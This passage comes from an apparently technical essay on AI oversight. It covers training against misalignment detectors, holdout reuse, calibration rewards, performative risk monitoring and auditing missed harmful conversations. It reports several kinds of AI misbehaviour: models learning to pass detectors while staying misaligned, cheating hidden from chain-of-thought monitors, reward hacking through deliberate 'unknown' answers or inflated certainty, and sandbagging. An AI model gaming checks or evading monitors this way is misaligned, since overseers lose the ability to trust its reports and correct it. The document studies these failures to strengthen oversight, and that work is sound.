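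MacDermott (2025) uses this reasoning in a forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, to argue that developers should keep such a test out of training. In his example, 90% of candidate models are misaligned, and the test correctly classifies 90% of the aligned models and 90% of the misaligned ones. If developers rerun training until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead penalise failure during training, he expects the chance to stay at about 10%, provided that every misaligned model that fails is only a small change away from a misaligned model that passes, because training would make that change.

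The calculation for reruns is sound under its assumptions, but the prediction about training is an intuition about what is easiest for the optimiser to reach. In the probe experiments described earlier, training against updated probes made some models more honest, so the prediction doesn't always hold. MacDermott also concedes that selection helps little when the test is weak. If only 1% of candidates are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

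A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, compares the two strategies with Bayes' rule in odds form:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models/pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on the test may reduce the ratio of pass rates but raise the odds that a model is aligned before it takes the test. In the company's case, suppose training on the test makes 96% of candidates aligned but lets every model pass. The test no longer separates aligned models from misaligned ones, but only 4% of the models that pass are misaligned, compared with 9.5% under selection. If training only teaches misaligned models to pass, 50% of the models that pass are misaligned. Every model passes in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence to tell which has happened.

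Selection also changes which kind of misaligned model is left. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* points out that removing the detectable schemers raises the share of both aligned models and undetectable schemers. Suppose the misaligned models that pass the company's test would pass it every time. They make up 5% of all candidates but 9.5% of those that pass. The total risk of misalignment falls from 50% to 9.5%, but the risk of getting a model that the test can't expose nearly doubles. This matters if the company could have used a detectably misaligned model safely under supervision.

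### When the reruns have something in common

Real training runs share data, methods and staff, so their failures are related. According to the reply to MacDermott, each failure should therefore lower the developer's confidence in the remaining ideas. For example, suppose the company's approach is equally likely to be good, with 90% of its models aligned, or poor, with 10% aligned. On average, half of all candidates are still misaligned, and the test is the same as before.

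| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 5 | 49% |

After five failures the approach is almost certainly the poor one, so even a pass is weak evidence that the model is aligned. If the company always continues until a model passes, the average chance of ending up with a misaligned one is 25%. The same thing happened with the service that kept retrying difficult requests. A developer who simply tries again ignores the information in each rejection. A company should therefore record how many models failed and set a limit on attempts before it starts.

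Changing the training recipe in response to a failure can raise or lower the risk. The developer may find and remove the cause, which makes later models better. But the change may instead affect only what the test measures. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge preferred, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects. The weights did not change, but every later use of the new prompt would have relied on the same vocabulary.

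### How repeated use wears out a test

When developers use a test to pick the best of several models, the winner's score overstates its quality on average, even if the test is unbiased. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a model, each of which would pass 90% of all possible tasks, and tests each version on its own random sample of 400 tasks. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in each result, is 1.5 percentage points. The best of 20 such results is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so the winner appears to pass about 92.8% of tasks. On new tasks it would fall back to 90%. Choosing it does no harm, because the other versions are no better.

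The problem is worse when each result influences the next version. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the example of machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit models, see their scores on hidden data and adjust the models. Scores can keep rising after real performance has stopped improving, because the models begin to fit the quirks of the hidden data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random variables and a label decided by a coin toss. An analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label was at least one standard deviation from zero in both sets and in the same direction. About 500 variables meet this condition by luck. A classifier that combined 500 of them appeared to be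 over 63% accurate on both sets, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. Because the analyst had used the held-out data to choose the variables, it could no longer provide an independent estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

The paper's remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the held-out data. For each question, such as how often a model passes, it compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with noise added. After a fixed number of these held-out answers, it stops answering questions. In the experiment with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery.

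The method is based on differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the answers. *The Generic Holdout* compares how many questions a dataset of n records can support when each question may depend on earlier answers. Ordinary reuse supports a number roughly proportional to n, and the reusable holdout supports about n². Dwork and colleagues show that the total can be far larger if the two datasets rarely disagree, since only disagreements use up the budget.

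For AI monitoring, the records could be test tasks, and the question could be how often a model triggers the monitor on them. But by the paper's formula, the formal guarantee requires about 5.5 million tasks to answer 100 questions to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say their theoretical settings aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with far fewer records.

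A reusable holdout also protects only against overfitting to a particular sample of tasks. If a model has learned a phrase that fools the monitor on every task, Thresholdout will accurately show that the monitor rarely raises an alarm, and so would testing on new tasks. Only better labels or a different monitor could reveal the error.

A simpler precaution is to tell the training team only whether a model passed. Dwork and colleagues' other method, SparseValidate, likewise gives only yes-or-no answers. If the team stops at the first pass, every earlier answer is "fail", so the answers give it almost no guidance on how to fit the test. If each bad model has a 1% chance of passing because of a lucky sample of tasks, the chance that any bad model passes this way in 20 attempts is at most 20%. A list of failed tasks would help the team find real faults, but it would also make it easier to fit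 the next model to those tasks.

### Repairing only what the monitor finds

A monitor can also guide repairs to the training tasks. While training a frontier model, OpenAI used its chain-of-thought monitor to decide which suspicious attempts to investigate, then fixed the faults that had made cheating possible. Baker and colleagues call this a very small selection pressure. OpenAI repaired only the faults the monitor helped it find, so cheating that left no trace in the reasoning could keep earning reward and become more common. The researchers had found no evidence of this.

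The effect is probably weaker than that of a penalty. Under a penalty for suspicious reasoning, the model earns more reward by not mentioning its cheating, and this is true on every task where it cheats. A repair removes the reward for a particular trick whether or not the model mentions it, and one flagged attempt may be enough to reveal the fault. If the monitor flags only 1% of the attempts that use a trick, independently each time, the chance that it flags none of 300 is about 5%. Developers are therefore likely to discover common tricks even if the model rarely mentions them. Rare tricks and those the model never mentions are the most likely to survive, and as developers repair the other faults, these become the only forms of cheating that still earn reward.

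## What happens to confidence scores that are rewarded or acted on?

When developers penalise a suspicion score, training always pushes it down. A confidence score, by contrast, has a correct value. If a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, that score is accurate, and a higher one would be less accurate. A developer who can check the answers can therefore reward accurate confidence instead of high confidence.

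### Four kinds of confidence

Stated confidence is a number the model writes next to its answer. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigned to the words of the answer as it produced them. Agreement is the share of repeated attempts at a question that reach the same answer. A correctness probe uses the model's activations to predict whether the answer is right.

Confidence is calibrated if, for every value x,

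Pr(answer is right | confidence = x) = x

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

A calibrated score can still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on 63% of questions and always reports 63% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.5, no better than chance.

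Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, compared all four kinds on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Confidence signal | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Token probabilities | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Probe of correctness | 0.02 | 0.82 |

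Stated confidence did worst because the model nearly always rated its confidence 8 or more out of 10, although only 63% of its answers were right. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question.

### What different rewards teach

Suppose an answer is right with probability 0.7 and the model reports a confidence q between 0 and 1. One simple reward is +q if the answer is right and −q if it is wrong. On average, the model earns

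0.7q − 0.3q = 0.4q

The expected reward grows with the reported confidence q, so the best report is 100%. The same is true for any answer that is more likely right than wrong, while the best report for an answer that is more likely wrong than right is 0%. Training on this reward therefore teaches the model to report only 0% or 100%.

The Brier score, introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, uses squared error instead. As a reward, it is −(1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which gives an average of

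−0.7(1 − q)² − 0.3q² = −0.21 − (q − 0.7)²

The best report is now 70%, and reporting 100% adds 0.09 to the average penalty. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report always earns the best average score. The logarithmic score, ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stated confidence doesn't affect this reward, yet the training tends to make models overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that reinforcement learning inflates confidence, whereas training on example answers leaves it calibrated. Training on example answers after reinforcement learning restored calibration.

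### When the model also chooses its answer

A model in training can change its answers as well as its confidence. If it reports its true chance p of being right, its average Brier reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 for the answer with a 70% chance. The reward is zero, the highest possible, when the answer is certain to be right, but also when it is certain to be wrong. A model could therefore earn a perfect score by writing "unknown" every time with 0% confidence. Its confidence scores would be accurate but useless, much like those of the performatively optimal monitor that gives every output the same score.

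Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding 1 for a right answer. With honest confidence, the average reward becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

If a model is rewarded for a correct answer, minus a Brier penalty on its stated confidence, and it reports its true chance p of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model gets the highest reward by giving the answer it is most likely to get right and reporting its true chance. This result depends on the penalty's weight. If the Brier penalty counts k times, the average is p − kp(1 − p), which at first falls as p rises from zero if k is above 1. With k = 2, a deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence gets a higher reward than any honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of being right. With a logarithmic penalty, this threshold is about 65% even at a weight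 of 1.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests these predictions on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions about several source texts after the researchers removed some of them.

| Reward | A wrong answer pays better below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
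| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice Brier | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the theory predicts, the model gave up a larger share of its right answers on harder questions. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

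The incentive did not always have this effect. On one mathematics dataset, doubling the Brier penalty hardly changed accuracy, while on another it reduced accuracy to almost zero. Tan and colleagues do not establish why the results differed. Meeting all their theoretical conditions does not guarantee good training either. One reward that met them reached only 33% on the easier questions of the second dataset, compared with 53% for rewarding correctness alone.

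### Does calibration carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed neither, one or both of these paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. Accuracy was almost the same with their reward (62.1%) as with ordinary training for correctness (63.0%).

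Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the logarithmic score, which would give a model an incentive to answer wrongly if it could choose its answer. So they had the model answer first, then kept that answer fixed and rewarded only the confidence score. The reward could still have changed the model's later answers through feedback spillover, but accuracy stayed at 63%.

The first number in each pair in the table is for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (Damani and colleagues) or the untrained model (Bani-Harouni and colleagues). The second is for the model trained with the calibration reward.

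| Test questions | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, familiar | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, unfamiliar | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| TriviaQA, familiar | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| MedQA (medicine), unfamiliar | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA, unfamiliar | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

Calibration carried over only partly to the six unfamiliar datasets, where confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 percentage points on average. The untrained model's error was about twice as large, at 40 points, and ordinary training had made it worse. On CommonsenseQA, the calibration error did not improve. AUROC held up better, rising on every unfamiliar dataset. An operator with some labelled answers from the new task could then correct the confidence scores without retraining the model, for example by treating a stated 90% as 65%.

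Training with a calibration reward improved confidence scores more than instructions did. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. A separate classifier trained to predict the ordinary model's mistakes had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, but 0.24 on the unfamiliar datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest that the reward may generalise well because the model gets better at the task during training, so its confidence has to keep adapting. If so, feedback made the confidence signal more robust in this case.

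These methods also have limits. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the confidence values it produces during training. If it never writes 30%, no reward can teach it when 30% would be right. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the training steps that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error, and they train accuracy and calibration separately. This conflict is compatible with the p² result, which describes the best possible model, not how training reaches it.

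Developers can also calibrate the agreement among a model's answers instead of its stated confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a reward for agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones. Training with this reward cut the average calibration error on four datasets by up to 57% compared with the untrained model, and the gains extended to unfamiliar datasets.

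### Certainty as its own reward

All the calibration rewards above need someone to check the answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, did without this by rewarding a model only for its own certainty. At each token, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token, p, with a distribution U that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

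self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

With a vocabulary of four words, self-certainty is 0 when all four are equally probable, and about 2.1 when one has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each. The formula doesn't use the right answer. The method relies on the model being more certain when it is right, and the reward does nothing to maintain that connection.

Rewarding self-certainty worked well at first. After training on 7,500 mathematics problems, a three-billion-parameter model solved 61.2% of test problems, up from 54.4% and close to the 63.6% it reached when rewarded for matching the true answers. Its score on unfamiliar programming tasks rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with true answers brought no gain on them. Self-certainty also separated right from wrong mathematics answers better than it did after ordinary training. For the programming tasks, the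 main results cover accuracy but not whether self-certainty still separated right answers from wrong ones.

The result depended on which model computed the score. When a frozen copy of the original model did, the model in training learned within about 100 steps to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text raised the average certainty, and accuracy collapsed. A frozen copy was a safeguard in the earlier experiments with probes, but here the model in training could inflate the score just by changing its text. Zhao and colleagues saw no such exploitation when the current model computed the score.

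Later studies found that the current model's score fails too. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on two other small models, and in both, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on test problems fell to zero. The paper's own method rewards an answer only if it beats most other attempts at several levels of certainty, from its most certain tokens to its least certain. This delayed the decline, and one model finished training with an average accuracy of 39.2%, compared with 34.5% for the best version trained on plain self-certainty.

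Even the early gains may be smaller than they look. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined a model's answers to 500 mathematics problems before and during training on its own certainty. In the first 20 steps, the number of right answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288. But the number of right answers in any format went from 291 to 289, so the model had mostly learned to format its answers correctly. After 40 steps, only 261 were right. (The paper's text gives 235, but according to its detailed counts, that is the number of wrong answers.) The model also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark the point where it reconsiders.

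### Why certainty stops being informative

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards, including one for agreeing with the majority of the model's own attempts. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest, but even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

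This happens because these rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers. He et al. prove that under majority voting, if the majority answer stays the same and each training step makes it more likely, its probability approaches 100%, whether it is right or wrong. When they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for certainty, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

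Rewarding a model when its attempts at a question agree can raise its accuracy while making agreement useless as a confidence signal. Suppose attempts agree 90% of the time on half of all questions and 60% of the time on the other half, and the majority answer is right in 90% and 60% of cases respectively. Agreement is then perfectly calibrated. If training pushes agreement to 100% on every question without changing any majority answer, the share of single attempts that are right may well rise, to 75%. But every answer now has a confidence of 100%, so the calibration error is 0.25 and the AUROC is 0.5, meaning that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

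In an extreme case, a model gives every question the same answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed. Its reasoning still contained the right answers, so a monitor that compared the reasoning with the final answers could have detected the mismatch.

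Oddly, this collapse depends on the number of training problems. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues found that training on up to 128 problems was stable, while 512 or more led to collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this as a race. With N problems, each gets only 1/N of the training signal, so the model settles on separate answers more slowly as N grows. A general preference for one answer, such as 0, collects the signal from all the problems and grows at a speed that doesn't depend on N. The preference wins if N exceeds roughly

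N_c = ln(1/δ)/(λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the chance bias that starts the process, λ is how strongly the shared preference affects each problem, and G is smaller when the model starts out more confident. Halving λ therefore roughly quadruples the number of problems that training can safely use.

Ding's simulations matched the formula. In a small neural network, removing the shared preference prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. A version of the theory adapted to networks ranked the runs by risk, but its yes-or-no predictions were no better than always predicting collapse. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the question of when training without labels works is still unsettled.

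### Abstaining below a threshold

Confidence can also guide what a system does while it answers. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times and weighted each answer's vote by the model's stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. Systems can also use confidence to decide when not to answer, but whether a model learns to abstain sensibly depends on the reward. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

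Tan and colleagues build on a remedy by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). Answering then pays on average if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which is true exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points, and a model with a 70% chance of being right should abstain. Averaging this quiz over all thresholds, with weights of 2(1 − t), gives exactly the reward for correctness and Brier score that Damani and colleagues used. A model trained on that reward therefore learns a confidence that suits many thresholds, and the operator can choose one later.

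Abstention changes which answers are left to measure. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on 600 questions and gets 90% of them right, and reports 50% on another 400 and gets 30% right. Its calibration error is 0.11 and its AUROC is 0.82. If it abstains below 80%, only the first 600 answers remain. The calibration error falls to 0.05, which looks like an improvement, while the AUROC falls to 0.5, which looks like degradation. The model and its confidence scores haven't changed, and both differences come from leaving out the 400 uncertain questions. To compare two versions of a model, a developer should have both answer every question in a test set, including those on which they would normally abstain.

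### Stopping early and handing over

A reasoning model can save computation by checking its confidence as it works and stopping at the first high reading. This makes it more likely to stop on a reading that is high by chance. For example, a model might face 1,000 easy questions on which it has a 95% chance of being right and every confidence reading is above 90%. On another 1,000 questions, its chance of being right might be 60% however long it reasons, with each reading having a 5% chance of exceeding 90% by accident.

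At any single check, about 1,050 confidence readings are above 90%, and 93% of those answers are right. But over 20 independent checks, the model will get at least one such reading on 64% of the hard questions and stop there. Only 81% of all the answers it stops on are right, while a developer who had tested the confidence at a fixed point in the reasoning would expect 93%. Developers therefore have to measure calibration at the points where the model actually stops, and they need a separate run without early stopping to find out what longer reasoning would have achieved. Training on certainty could make this worse, since a model that seldom reconsiders will probably reach the threshold sooner on wrong answers too.

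Deciding which uncertain cases to hand to a person requires a good ranking more than exact confidence scores. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways for agents to estimate their confidence, and all of them overstated the success rate. The scores still ranked cases usefully, so an operator could hand over the least certain 10% even if the stated percentages were wrong.

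When a system hands a case over to a person, the record contains the person's result, and the model may never produce its own answer. Suppose the model reports 40% confidence on a group of these cases and would succeed in 40% of them, while the person succeeds in 95%. If the operator recalibrates the confidence scores on the final results, a score of 40% becomes 95%. The system then stops handing these cases over, and the success rate falls from 95% to 40%.

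## How can a monitor be checked when its alarms change the outcome?

An alarm can look false afterwards if it prevents the event it predicted. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in medicine. TREWS, a hospital warning system, estimates how likely a patient under standard care is to develop septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection. If doctors respond to a warning with extra treatment, such as antibiotics, nobody observes how the patient would have fared without it.

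Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into 200 at high risk and 800 at low risk. Without extra treatment, 50% of the first group and 5% of the second would develop the complication. Doctors treat 90% of the high-risk patients, and treatment lowers their risk to 10%. Then 28 of the 200 develop the complication, so 14% of the warnings appear correct instead of 50%, although the model is as accurate as before. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) proves that a change in how people make decisions is enough to shift a predictor's error rates, even if the population stays the same. It recommends judging a predictor by what would have happened without the intervention.

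### Watching only the untreated patients

Checking the model only on untreated patients is an obvious approach that can mislead, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. Most untreated patients have a low predicted risk, and the mix of patients left untreated changes whenever doctors come to trust the model more or less.

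In the example, 20 high-risk patients and all 800 low-risk ones go untreated. The model is wrong about 10 of the high-risk patients, who stay well, and 40 of the low-risk ones, who fall ill, so its error rate is 6.1%. If doctors lose trust in the model and treat only 10% of high-risk patients, 180 go untreated instead of 20. The error rate among untreated patients then rises to 13.3%, and a monitoring procedure that tracks it may raise an alarm even though the model hasn't changed. In a simulation by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, doctors began to follow the predictions more closely after the first 200 patients, and a procedure of this kind raised far too many false alarms.

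Their solution is to monitor performance at each level of predicted risk. In the example, 50% of untreated high-risk patients develop the complication, no matter how many high-risk patients the doctors treat. For a yes-or-no classifier, the equivalent measures are the positive and negative predictive values, which are the shares of its positive and negative predictions that are correct.

This works if either of two assumptions holds. The first, conditional exchangeability, is that treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk would have fared equally well without treatment. It fails if doctors pick out the sickest patients using signs that aren't in the model's data. The second allows for such signs but requires the resulting bias to stay constant. For example, suppose that without treatment, the actual risk for all patients with a predicted risk of 50% rises from 50% to 58%,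 while the risk for those left untreated rises from 40% to 48%. The untreated group understates the risk by 10 percentage points both times, so it still gives the correct increase of 8 points. In a simulation that broke this assumption at the worst possible moment, the chance of detecting a real decline fell by 30%.

Doctors' high trust in a model can also delay the discovery of a real fault. When Feng, Gossmann and colleagues made a model deteriorate most for high-risk patients, detection took longer the more closely doctors followed the model, because fewer of those patients went untreated. One standard remedy weights each untreated patient by the inverse of the chance of going untreated, so a patient with a 1% chance counts as 100. At the highest level of trust, this method never detected the fault, even when given the true probabilities.

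### Six procedures for one risk model

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several procedures for monitoring a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can schedule a follow-up appointment or discharge the patient without one. The study combined three criteria with data from either ordinary practice or a trial that assigns follow-up partly at random. The table shows the assumptions each combination requires.

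| What the procedure checks | Doctors decide as usual | Follow-up partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above a minimum | Exchangeability, and every patient could get either option | Every patient could get either option |
| The same, within each chosen subgroup | Exchangeability, and every patient could get either option | Every patient could get either option |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme for any subgroup | Exchangeability | Neither |

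In a trial, designers can make sure every patient could get either option. In ordinary practice, an accurate model makes this less likely, because doctors then treat nearly everyone it marks as high-risk.

The researchers simulated 12 kinds of deterioration, each starting at the 500th patient. The third criterion consistently gave the best chance of detection, although it is harder to interpret and can react to a fault in a very small subgroup. Randomisation sped up detection when the deterioration affected predictions for patients with follow-up, the less common option, but slowed it when the deterioration affected predictions for patients without follow-up. A seventh procedure ignored the effect of treatment. It was the fastest when risk rose for all patients, partly because the warnings had begun to look wrong as soon as doctors acted on them, but in other cases it was among the slowest.

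### Separating a prediction from the features behind it

To predict what a new model would do, a developer needs to know how much of an outcome the old predictions caused. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when past data can show this. Suppose the outcome is

y = αx + βŷ

where x is a feature, ŷ is the prediction and β is the prediction's effect. If the old model always predicted ŷ = 2x, the outcome is (α + 2β)x, and the data reveal only the sum. A slope of 5 could mean that α is 1 and β is 2, or that α is 5 and the prediction had no effect. More data of the same kind will not help, because no two cases have the same feature but different predictions.

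Adding some randomness to the predictions solves the problem. If cases with x = 1 randomly receive predictions of 2 or 3, and their outcomes average 5 and 7 respectively, β must be 2. Without randomness, the developer has to rely on the prediction having a different mathematical form from the feature's own effect. If the old model predicted 2x + x² and the feature's own effect is known to be a straight line, any curve in the outcomes must come from the prediction. If the prediction is a yes-or-no alarm, a sudden jump in outcomes at the alarm threshold shows its effect, provided that nothing else jumps there. This comparison is reliable only near the threshold, unless the effects of the feature and the prediction are additive.

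Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang tested these ideas on census data with simulated effects. When the old predictions were an exact linear function of the features, including them in the analysis made forecasts for a new model worse. When the old predictions contained a little random noise, the same analysis did as well as one based on data from the new model. This approach requires developers to record each prediction when the model makes it, and many datasets lack these records.

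Randomisation can also show whether there is any feedback at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign positive and negative predictions at random and compare the outcomes. If p is the average outcome rate and d is the difference between the two groups, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group is equivalent to

N = 3.84 × 2p(1 − p)/d²

Detecting a difference between 30% and 20% takes about 144 cases per group, between 3% and 2% about 1,900, and between 0.7% and 0.6% about 50,000. With these numbers, the test detects a true difference only about half the time, and raising this to 80% takes roughly twice as many cases. The test may therefore be impractical for rare misbehaviour.

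These methods suit a fixed AI model whose monitor acts on one conversation at a time. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang assume that a prediction changes the outcome but not the features, and that it affects only the case it is about. An attacker who rewords a refused request violates the first assumption. Training the model on the monitor's score violates both, because it changes the features of every later output.

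### What a blocked output still shows

AI developers have one advantage over doctors. If a monitor blocks a reply that contains working malware, a reviewer can still read the reply and confirm that the monitor was right. This works for any label that describes the text itself, but the reviewer can't find out what harm the text would have done. The user might have attacked a hospital with the malware or never run it.

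Blocking an agent can also hide what it would have done. Suppose a monitor stops a coding agent that has just listed a customer's database files. The agent may have been about to delete them or back them up, but the record ends before anyone can tell.

Some properties are hard to label even from a complete record. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A weak answer looks the same whether the model couldn't do better or chose not to, so a reviewer has to compare at least two runs. Xu proves that the balanced accuracy of any monitor that sees one record is at most

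½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures from 0 to 1 how much the records of good and bad behaviour differ. If TV is 0.4, no reviewer of single records can exceed 70%, however many records the audit includes.

### Auditing the conversations nobody flagged

Suppose 700 of a service's 100,000 conversations are harmful. The monitor flags 1,000, 600 of which are harmful. Reviewers who read all the flagged conversations learn that the monitor's precision is 60%. They don't see the other 100 harmful conversations, so they can't calculate the monitor's recall, which is 600/700, or 86%.

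The developer can estimate the number of misses by reviewing a random sample of the 99,000 unflagged conversations. In a sample of 1,000, each miss found represents an estimated 99 misses among all the unflagged conversations.

| Misses in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses overall | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 99 | 86% |
| 2 | 19% | 198 | 75% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 297 or more | 67% or less |

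More than a third of such audits would find no misses, making the monitor look perfect. A developer who finds no misses should therefore report a limit instead of an estimate. Here, the developer can say with 95% confidence that there are fewer than about 300 misses, so recall is at least 67%.

A sample of 10,000 conversations would contain between 5 and 16 misses about 95% of the time, so estimated recall would fall between 79% and 92%. But at five minutes per conversation, the review would take one full-time reviewer about 21 weeks (833 hours, up from 83).

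A weighted audit estimates the number of misses more accurately from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily from conversations that are more likely to be harmful. Suppose 80 of the 100 misses are among the 5,000 conversations that scored just below the alarm threshold. The developer reviews 500 of these and 500 of the other 94,000, then counts each miss in the first sample as 10 and each miss in the second as 188. The typical error in the estimate is 67, compared with 99 for a simple random audit of 1,000 conversations. A simple random audit would need about 2,200 conversations to do as well.

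This gain depends on the monitor's scores still being informative, and feedback can make them less so. If a model has learned to make its harmful outputs score very low, all 100 misses may be among the 94,000. The weighted audit then finds none of them 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the simple audit. Its estimate is still right on average, because every conversation has a known chance of selection, but a single audit is more likely to be falsely reassuring. Using a second, unrelated monitor's scores to choose the sample would reduce this risk.

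Even a low rate of reviewer error can distort the estimated recall. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of harmless conversations as harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten false misses and one real miss, and the estimated recall drops to 36%. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss, which takes little work because there are only about 11.

AI reviewers can read far more conversations than people can. If an AI reviewer with the same 1% false-alarm rate reads all 99,000 unflagged conversations and recognises 90 of the 100 misses, people need to check only about 1,080 conversations to find those 90. Checking 1,000 random ones would turn up about one miss. But the AI reviewer may overlook the same kinds of harm as the monitor, so the developer still needs a random sample of what both let through. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With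 False Alarms* describes a study in which AI reviewers caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

AI review can be expensive too. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hack by a swarm of AI agents. METR's team spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments, and was still unsure whether its AI reviewers' reports were truthful.

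Finding misses doesn't guarantee that a developer can fix them. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a method for repairing safety classifiers after a change in their data. The method repaired 79 of 100 cases with up to four audits of 300 labels each, and 87 with as many labels as the data allowed. In one failed case, 13 audits used up 3,720 labels and recall ended at its starting level.

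### Letting some alarms pass

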